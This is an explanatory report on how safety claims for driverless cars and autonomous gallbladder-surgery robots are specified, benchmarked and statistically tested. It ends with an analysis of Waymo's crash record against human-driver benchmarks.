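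where v and v_obs are the speeds of the automated car and the vehicle ahead, b and b_obs are their hardest braking, and t is the automated car's reaction time. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second. With b = 6 and t = 0.4, the values Lin and colleagues used, and an assumed b_obs of 10, the car must stay 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 metres behind.

Translating the law into a formula requires decisions that the legal text leaves open. The law requires the following distance "generally", while the formula requires it always. For simplicity, Lin and colleagues also leave out the exception for another vehicle cutting in, so an automated car would violate their rule whenever someone squeezed in front of it.

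Rules can also conflict. Lin and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes manoeuvres and a checker rejects the unsafe ones. On one simulated German street, the car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second. At that speed it could keep the required distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. None of the three proposed manoeuvres satisfied all the rules, so the car made an emergency stop. A specification therefore has to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

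The formula above gives only a yes or no, but signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives a margin. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes this margin, the "robustness degree", as a measure of how strongly a machine's behaviour satisfies a rule. In the example, a gap of 24 metres satisfies the rule by 2.7 metres, and a gap of 20 metres violates it by 1.3 metres. The same logic can set time limits, so F[0,10] stopped means that the car must come to a stop within the next ten seconds.

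For gallbladder removal, the surgical rule is that the robot must not cut the cystic duct or artery until it has established the "critical view of safety" and the clips are on. *Cholec80-CVS*, a dataset for testing whether AI can recognise this view, lists its three criteria:

- Only two structures connect to the gallbladder.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- The triangle between the ducts and the liver is clear of other tissue.

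A first attempt at the formula is

(¬cut) U (view ∧ clipped)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". "Cut" means only dividing the duct or artery. If the term included all cutting, the robot could never clear away the tissue that hides the duct and artery.

This version has two mistakes. U requires that the right side eventually becomes true, so a robot that sensibly gives up and hands over to a surgeon would violate the rule. And once the view and the clips have been in place for a moment, the formula no longer restricts anything, even if a clip then slips off. A better version is

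G( cut → (view ∧ clipped) )

which requires both conditions whenever the robot cuts, and is satisfied if it never does. "View" here means that someone or something has confirmed the three criteria for the structure the robot is about to cut.

Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee a low injury rate. *Evidence-based surgery for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found that surgical societies support the critical view, but that only one randomised trial had compared it with a less thorough method. That trial favoured the critical view. In an autonomous robot, a learned component would probably decide whether "view" is true. Bensalem and colleagues note that the requirement for such a component is commonly a limit on its error rate. The developer still has to set that limit, because the logic only determines when the robot may cut.

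### Three ways to choose a tolerable rate

The most popular way to set a tolerable rate of harm is a human benchmark. The EU regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A human benchmark is easy to explain, but the result depends on which humans the developer picks. It also allows avoidable harm, because if a car is already 20% safer than human drivers, the benchmark gives the manufacturer no reason to make even cheap repairs to a fault.

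British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra sensor costs £1,000 per car and prevents one death for every 10,000 cars, which is £10 million per death. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor costs five times what it is worth, and reasonable people can disagree over whether that is grossly more. The principle keeps pressure on companies to improve, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of harm to test against.

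A tolerable rate of harm can be set as an absolute number, as in aviation, but somebody has to justify that number. A fixed limit can also be combined with a duty to keep reducing the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and expects further reductions below that for as long as they are reasonable. This combination is probably best for a new machine, with the performance of human drivers or surgeons helping to set the limit.

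### The European figure of one death in ten million hours

A footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change the figure.

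Road deaths are usually counted per mile, so a comparison requires a speed. At an average of 30 miles per hour:

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first half of that year, using a broader count of deaths. The European figure is about 30% of the American rate.

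How strict the criterion is depends on the vehicle's speed. At 60 miles per hour it allows 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 10 miles per hour it allows 1.0. A slow shuttle could meet it while killing about as many people per mile as ordinary American traffic, which includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and driving on high-speed roads.

The number of deaths the criterion allows depends on the number of vehicles. The EU's small-series scheme limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. If 1,500 vehicles each run for 3,000 hours a year, the criterion allows 0.45 deaths a year, or about one every two years. For 100,000 vehicles, it allows 30 a year. The March amendment added requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift the limit for that use, and the limit may later be lifted for other uses.

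A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk, and the JRC mentions injuries, collisions and the energy of impacts. The JRC also calls 10⁻⁷ an example and points out that it comes from accident totals for all drivers, although the regulation directs manufacturers to consider how competent and careful drivers perform, where data exist.

### A risk budget for gallbladder surgery

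Once a developer has a tolerable rate for a whole operation, it can divide it among the robot's actions. Suppose bile duct injury must stay below 0.3% of gallbladder removals, and the operation has 20 critical actions, such as placing a clip or dividing a duct. The chance that at least one action causes an injury is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related. If every action gets an equal share, each may fail harmfully in

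0.3% ÷ 20 = 0.015% of cases, or about one in 6,700

The shares needn't be equal. A developer could give half the budget to the two riskiest actions, which allows 0.075% for each, and leave about 0.008% for each of the other 18. The robot may also make more errors if somebody catches them. With equal shares, if the supervising surgeon stops nine wrong actions in ten, the robot can err in 0.15% of actions. If the surgeon has come to trust the robot and stops only half of them, the limit is 0.03%.

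The tolerable rate of harm per action depends on how the developer counts actions. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites a calculation by Sedlack, who took one major injury in 1,500 operations as acceptable and converted it to 95 defects per million opportunities. This implies about seven opportunities for injury per operation. If each operation had 20 opportunities, the same injury rate would allow 33 defects per million.

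The JRC warns against simply adding up residual risks, because the remaining failures tend to occur in rare and unusual conditions. An action might fail in 0.01% of all patients but in 10% of those with an unusual duct. The robot should not operate on those patients, even though the overall failure rate would look acceptable.

The starting figure of 0.3% also needs checking. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) reports that large studies find bile duct injuries in 0.08% to 0.3% of laparoscopic operations, so 0.3% is at the top of the range. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

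The most useful data for a robot developer come from *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025), which covers 737,908 American Medicare patients aged 66 or over. The rate of bile duct injuries that needed surgical reconstruction within a year was 0.23% for ordinary laparoscopic surgery and 0.72% for robot-assisted surgery. The robot-assisted rate was about three times as high in low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike, so sicker patients don't explain the difference, but surgeons still learning to use the robot might.

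| Benchmark | Injury rate | Allowance for each of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Major injuries in planned operations (*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*) | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Laparoscopic, low-risk patients (Mullens and colleagues) | 0.15% | 0.0075% |
| Laparoscopic, all patients (Mullens and colleagues) | 0.23% | 0.0115% |
| Top of the range in large studies (Bidarmaghz and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.015% |
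| Robot-assisted, all patients (Mullens and colleagues) | 0.72% | 0.036% |

These sources define injury differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a developer could make its task seven times easier by choosing the bottom row as its benchmark instead of the top one. A limit of 0.3% would allow a robot to injure low-risk patients at twice the rate that surgeons do with ordinary laparoscopy.

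### Who sets the rate, and who bears the risk

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and the approval authority assesses them. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this at the draft stage, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should only demonstrate that they meet it. The ETSC is right, because the choice of benchmark can matter more than years of engineering, and the manufacturer profits from a lenient one. Regulators can make the decision themselves and still ask manufacturers, who know more about their own operating conditions, for that information. Public bodies can also supply the benchmark. *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, works out reference accident rates for different types of transport.

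Whoever sets the rate also has to decide whose risk it limits, because a good average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In the Medicare data, laparoscopic injury rates were 0.15%, 0.21% and 0.33% for the low-, medium- and high-risk thirds of patients, which averages 0.23%. A hypothetical autonomous robot with rates of 0.25%, 0.21% and 0.20% would average 0.22%, slightly better than the surgeons, but low-risk patients would be two-thirds more likely to be injured than with a surgeon. The hospital could avoid this by using the robot only for high-risk patients.

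Self-driving cars may increase the risk to people who did not choose to accept it. Suppose human drivers kill six vehicle occupants and four pedestrians over some distance, while an automated fleet kills two occupants and six pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. The EU regulation forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside it, but its definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level of risk for both groups. A safety claim should therefore give a separate rate of harm for each group that could be put at greater risk, although each additional rate requires more data.

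Some critics object to relying on averages at all, because a low average can hide conduct that nobody would excuse in a person. A fleet could kill fewer people than human drivers do, but regularly run one red light that its cameras can't make out, and kill a child there. A human driver who did that could be prosecuted, however good their record elsewhere. Courts likewise judge a surgeon by the operation in question, not by a career average.

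Defenders of averages reply that a death is just as bad when a careful driver causes it, so the policy that kills fewer people is better. This is a good reason to keep the rate, but it doesn't justify ignoring the red-light fault, since the operator can fix it or avoid the junction and save even more lives. A claim can include both a rate and rules of conduct, as the EU regulation does. A driverless car must obey traffic rules, and at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. The JRC describes the limit on residual risk as covering the cases that such requirements don't, so a good motorway record can't make up for a failed pedestrian test. Rules and averages conflict only where obeying a rule would cause more harm, for instance if a car has to cross a solid line to avoid a child. The specification should list those exceptions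 before release.

### How a claim goes wrong

A safety claim has to be limited to measurable conditions that are written down in advance, and it has to count harm that occurs while the system is leaving those conditions. Suppose a company says only that its shuttle is "safer than the average driver in normal city conditions". After a crash in drizzle, the company can say that drizzle isn't normal. It could also exclude a crash that happened while the shuttle was pulling over because of the rain, even though pulling over is one of the system's functions.

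The average driver is an easy benchmark for a slow shuttle, because national death rates include crashes at speeds the shuttle never reaches. Comparing the shuttle with buses and careful drivers on the same streets would be fairer.

The company may also have counted only collisions. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, lists other ways passengers can be harmed, including hard braking, doors, fire, electric shock, medical emergencies and assaults on board. A shuttle that brakes hard for shadows might never hit anyone but still throw standing passengers to the floor. In normal driving, the EU regulation limits vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to a horizontal acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, unless specific traffic rules apply.

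A better claim would be that the shuttle sends fewer than one passenger and fewer than one person outside it to hospital per million hours of operation, with 95% confidence for each rate. The claim would apply to 12 named streets, in daylight and with at most 5 millimetres of rain an hour. It would cover injuries from collisions, braking, doors and fire, including any that happen while the shuttle is stopping because the conditions have changed.

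## How many miles or operations a statistical claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that its shuttles send fewer than one passenger to hospital per million hours, a shuttle company needs about three million hours in which no passenger goes to hospital. Fifty shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take 20 years to accumulate those hours. The short calculation that gives three million hours works equally well for miles and surgical operations.

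### The rule of three

Suppose every operation has the same probability p of harming the patient, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that n operations in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The 95% is a property of the method, not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

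Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance depends on the confidence level required. At 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would require 422 million.

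Surgical claims need far less data because the harm is more common. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and found 18,259 bile duct injuries in 6.5 million gallbladder removals, or 0.28%. To show that a robot's injury rate is below 0.3%, a developer needs 998 consecutive operations without an injury, which a large clinical trial could provide.

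Dividing the risk among the robot's actions makes testing harder. Testing one of the 20 critical actions to its 0.015% share takes 20,000 clean repetitions, which means 20,000 operations if each includes that action once. A risk budget is useful for design, but testing the whole operation against the whole budget takes fewer repetitions.

If harm does occur during the test, the developer needs a larger multiplier than 3. Let m be the expected number of events, n × p. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the probability of seeing at most one event is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). This falls to 5% at m = 4.74, so the multiplier after one event is 4.74. The probability of seeing at most two events is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% at m = 6.30.

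| Harmful events seen | Multiplier | Miles to support 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Operations to support 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 998 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | about 1,580 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | about 2,100 |

Many published tables give larger multipliers. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists 3.69, 5.57 and 7.22, because its intervals also have a lower limit, which a safety claim doesn't need, and so allow only a 2.5% error at each end.

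### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A fleet has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. The chance of none rises to 9% for a fleet that is 20% safer and 74% for one that is ten times safer.

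To detect a modest improvement, the test has to allow some deaths and count them. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate H as known. They then calculate how far a fleet with a lower true rate λ must drive before its death count is convincingly below the human one:

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ)]²

For 95% confidence, z₁ is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real improvement. z₂ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%.

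If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, the test requires 5 billion miles for 50% power and 11.3 billion for 80%. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the fleet about 99. The difference is 25 deaths, and the fleet's count typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 99) by chance. If the fleet is only 5% safer, the test requires 215 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

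A regulator can shorten the test by requiring proof of a weaker claim, such as that the fleet is no more than 20% worse than human drivers. If the fleet is really 20% better, its performance is twice as far from that limit as from the human level, so the test needs only a quarter of the distance, about 2.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test. It suits a machine that probably helps but whose benefit nobody can yet measure.

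Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because the death rate for human drivers is uncertain and keeps changing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022, and by 2025 the rate fell back to 1.10. A fleet that took ten years to finish its test could therefore meet the benchmark set at the start but not the current one.

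The same formula applies to surgery. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of gallbladder removals and a robot in 0.24%, showing with 80% power that the robot is better takes about 41,000 robotic operations. A randomised trial would need about 93,000 patients in each group, because it has to estimate the surgeons' rate as well. Burns and colleagues put the number of gallbladder removals in the United Kingdom at about 50,000 a year. A trial can therefore show that a robot is roughly as safe as surgeons, but detecting a slight improvement would require national records.

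### The argument that testing can never be enough

Long before driverless cars, computer scientists argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time between failures is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

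Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of shortening the test, one of which is to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring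 the rate of joint failures directly would again take an impractical amount of testing. The same problem arises in a car whose camera and radar software are each meant to detect what the other misses, if both have trouble with the same scenes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

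t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. For an observer to give a system even odds of running a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, they must have been nearly that confident in it before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could justify such a strong belief. If a development method has produced n adequate systems out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next one to be adequate with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next system is inadequate is still one in twelve. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the real one.

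These arguments are correct, but they count less against cars and surgical robots than against aircraft. Human drivers averaging 30 miles per hour kill about 3 people per ten million hours, slightly above the rate at which Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliability" begins. Butler and Finelli also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. But a company with 10,000 cars, each running 3,000 hours a year, collects 30 million hours annually. One year without a death would support the EU's figure of one death per ten million hours. However, those cars would already be on public roads, so the evidence would come only after people had taken the risk.

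A statistical claim is even easier to support for surgery. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because human surgery fails fairly often.

### Adding what is known before the test

Strigini later helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining test results with earlier evidence. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, yet the details can determine the result when testing produces few or no failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only three numbers: an engineering goal ε for the failure rate, the probability θ that the system already meets it, and a floor below which no real vehicle's failure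 rate could fall. Of all the priors that fit these numbers, they use the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Their theorem shows that this worst prior contains just two possible failure rates. One, x₁, lies between the floor and the goal and has probability θ. The other, x₃, is above the goal and has probability 1 − θ. After k failures in n miles, the confidence that the true rate is at most p is at least

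C = θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

provided that p is higher than ε. If there are no failures, x₁ equals the goal and x₃ sits at the edge of the claim, p. The required distance is then approximately

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take human performance, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, as the claim p. Their engineering goal is a hundred times safer, and they are 90% sure before road testing that the car meets it. For 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(19 × 1/9) = 0.747, and dividing by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the distance is 476 million miles.

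The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior. At 50% prior confidence, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as with no prior, and at 95% it gives zero. The assessor therefore needs good reasons to be 90% sure that an untested car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence requires eight similar systems, all free of such faults. But demonstrating on the road that one of those eight was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27 billion miles without a death. Past projects can't provide that evidence yet, so the assessor has to rely on the backup systems.

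A single death also raises the total distance the theorem requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, given the same 90% prior and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. The prior includes the possibility that the car almost never kills anyone, and a death is so unlikely for such a car that it becomes strong evidence for the bad alternative. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² reduces the distance to about 920 million miles, so the choice of floor can matter a great deal after a death, even if it seems unimportant at the start.

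Conservative Bayesian inference is a sound way to use good prior evidence, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on that evidence. It cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how far the car drives.

### Counting injuries and crashes instead of deaths

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rates sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated the driving distance needed for each of the three.

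| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed with no events (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed if the fleet is 20% better (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, argued for counting crashes. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from being fatal, and driverless cars will still have them.

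Crash counts can stand in for deaths only if the machine's crashes are no deadlier than human ones. The human figures imply one death per 174 reported crashes. Suppose a driverless fleet halves the crash rate to 95 per 100 million miles, but one in 80 of its crashes is fatal. This could happen if it avoids minor bumps in traffic but still sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at speed. It would then kill 1.19 people per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do. Crash counts also leave out harm a vehicle does after the impact, as when the Cruise taxi in San Francisco made a collision worse by what it did afterwards.

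To show from the fleet's record alone that at most one in 174 of its crashes is fatal, the company would need 522 crashes without a death. That would take this fleet about 550 million miles, more than the zero-death test the company was trying to avoid would require. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as the speed and angle of each impact and what is known about how similar impacts injure people.

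The two counts must also include the same events. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of human crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. If a car's sensors record every scrape while human drivers report only serious crashes, the comparison overstates the car's relative risk. It may understate that risk if the human count comes from police reports and the car's count includes only the crashes its company selects.

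Disengagements, in which a human takes over from the test car, are a weaker substitute. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. A company can make its car look safer by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which reduces the number of disengagements but makes the test more dangerous.

In gallbladder surgery, an obvious substitute for counting injuries is checking whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety before cutting. Burns and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the view and fewer injuries. They could have missed a real effect, because two of the studies they reviewed had too few injuries to detect a difference, and in another only 12.4% of the surgeons' notes described the view correctly. But a developer can't yet convert "the robot achieved the view in 99% of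 operations" into an injury rate.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. This assumption fails when many trials share the same circumstances, such as one snowstorm or one surgical team. Running the same software in every car doesn't break it if the cars meet independently chosen situations. Suppose a developer collects its 998 clean operations in ten hospitals, and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.01. The usual correction for grouped data reduces the 998 operations to the equivalent of about 500 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to roughly 0.6%.

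Conditions also have to stay the same between testing and use. According to Burns and colleagues, an acutely inflamed gallbladder raises the odds of a bile duct injury by 74%, and being male raises them by 27%. A trial that mostly enrolled women having planned operations would provide little evidence about the risk to men arriving as emergencies.

Old evidence keeps some value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a car tested in winter and then used in summer, when the assessor was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result for a move to a new city. After 69 million clean miles in the old city, a company needs another 19 million in the new one if it is 99% sure that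 the new city is no more dangerous, and 170 million if it is 80% sure. The same calculation applies to a software update, which would otherwise reset the count to zero.

Reporting has to be complete, because a record with no injuries may only mean that follow-up was too short. In a Czech national register, *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* found 36 major injuries after laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons noticed 15 during the operation and found the other 21 only after the patient returned to hospital. If a robot trial counted only injuries noticed in the operating room, and missed the same share, 998 operations without a recorded injury would support an upper limit on the injury rate of 0.72% instead of 0.3%. The trial has to follow its patients after they go home, including those who are later treated elsewhere.

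The developer must also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a robot's true injury rate is exactly at the limit of 0.3%, and the developer plans 998 operations but extends the trial to 1,580 after one injury and to 2,100 after two. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing this robot, but the chance that it passes at least one of the three is about 9%. If the developer instead restarts the count after every injury and reports only the final run, the same robot will eventually pass with 998 injury-free operations in a row, on average after about 6,350 operations and 19 injuries. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring the developer to register the sample size and stopping rule before the first operation and to report every operation after that.

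## What the records of driverless cars and autonomous surgery experiments show

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but those miles must be free of deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. There is far less evidence on autonomous surgery. In a prominent 2025 experiment, a robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders, all taken from dead pigs.

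### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, a list of its crashes, and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

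| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The result has been stable since Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the fleet has now driven 38 times as far. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, divided the record at 56.7 million miles into eleven kinds of crash. The largest reduction in injury crashes was 96% (87% to 99%), for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest data show 15 injury crashes of this kind against an expected 404. Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury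 crashes against an expected 169.

*Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examines liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have drawn about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower, but because there were only two injury claims, the confidence interval for the injury reduction runs from 72% to 99%. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

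The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took Waymo's mileage from the company but classified the crashes and built the human benchmark themselves. In 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%), based on 14 Waymo crashes. In seven more, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If all seven are counted as injury crashes, and none of the unclear human crashes are, Waymo's rate is still 72% lower.

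### Building the human benchmark

Until June 2025, American rules required driverless-car companies to report almost any contact that caused damage. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. This difference can reverse a comparison of driverless and human crash rates. NHTSA's files for 2021 to 2024 contain 372 crashes of Waymo cars with no human operator. Over 50 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the police-reported human rate. Teoh and colleagues read each description in the same files and counted only the crashes they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their rate was 68% below the human one.

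This explains part of an early dispute. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, concluded from the first driverless fleets' crash reports that the fleets crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's researchers replied that the reports for driverless cars and human drivers covered different events. They were right, but the IIHS method of correcting for the mismatch depends on judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the IIHS test. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS readers. If Waymo's count rose in that proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to 61%.

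Waymo mostly avoids the problem of unreported crashes by comparing only those with injuries or airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. It then divides the human injury crash rate from police records by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes missing from those records. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes 74%. Waymo applies no correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

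The benchmark also has to match the streets. Waymo starts with police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It divides the map into small cells and calculates

benchmark = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose a city has a quiet district with two crashes per million miles and a busy centre with six. If people do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, their average is 2.8. A taxi that spends 70% of its miles in the centre needs a benchmark of 4.8.

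This adjustment matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found only 1.27, using a much larger area that includes Oakland. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources almost agree once the correction is removed. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. With the IIHS figure of 1.27 for San Francisco and no correction for unreported crashes anywhere, human drivers would have had about 425 injury crashes instead of 1,024. Waymo's 183 would still be 57% fewer. This is a harsh test because Waymo's cars drive in the denser part of the region.

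A simpler error is to compare a fleet's crashes per mile with the national number of crashes per mile. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet should be compared with the second figure, because its count includes every crash involving one of its vehicles, even if the other vehicle belongs to somebody else.

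### Who caused the crashes

Both Waymo and Teoh et al. count every crash, whoever caused it. This is the right choice for a main result, because removing the crashes that other people caused from Waymo's count alone would make the company look far safer than it is, and nobody has judged fault in 900,000 human crashes by the same method. Teoh et al. did judge fault in the 64 Waymo crashes, and thought the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of them.

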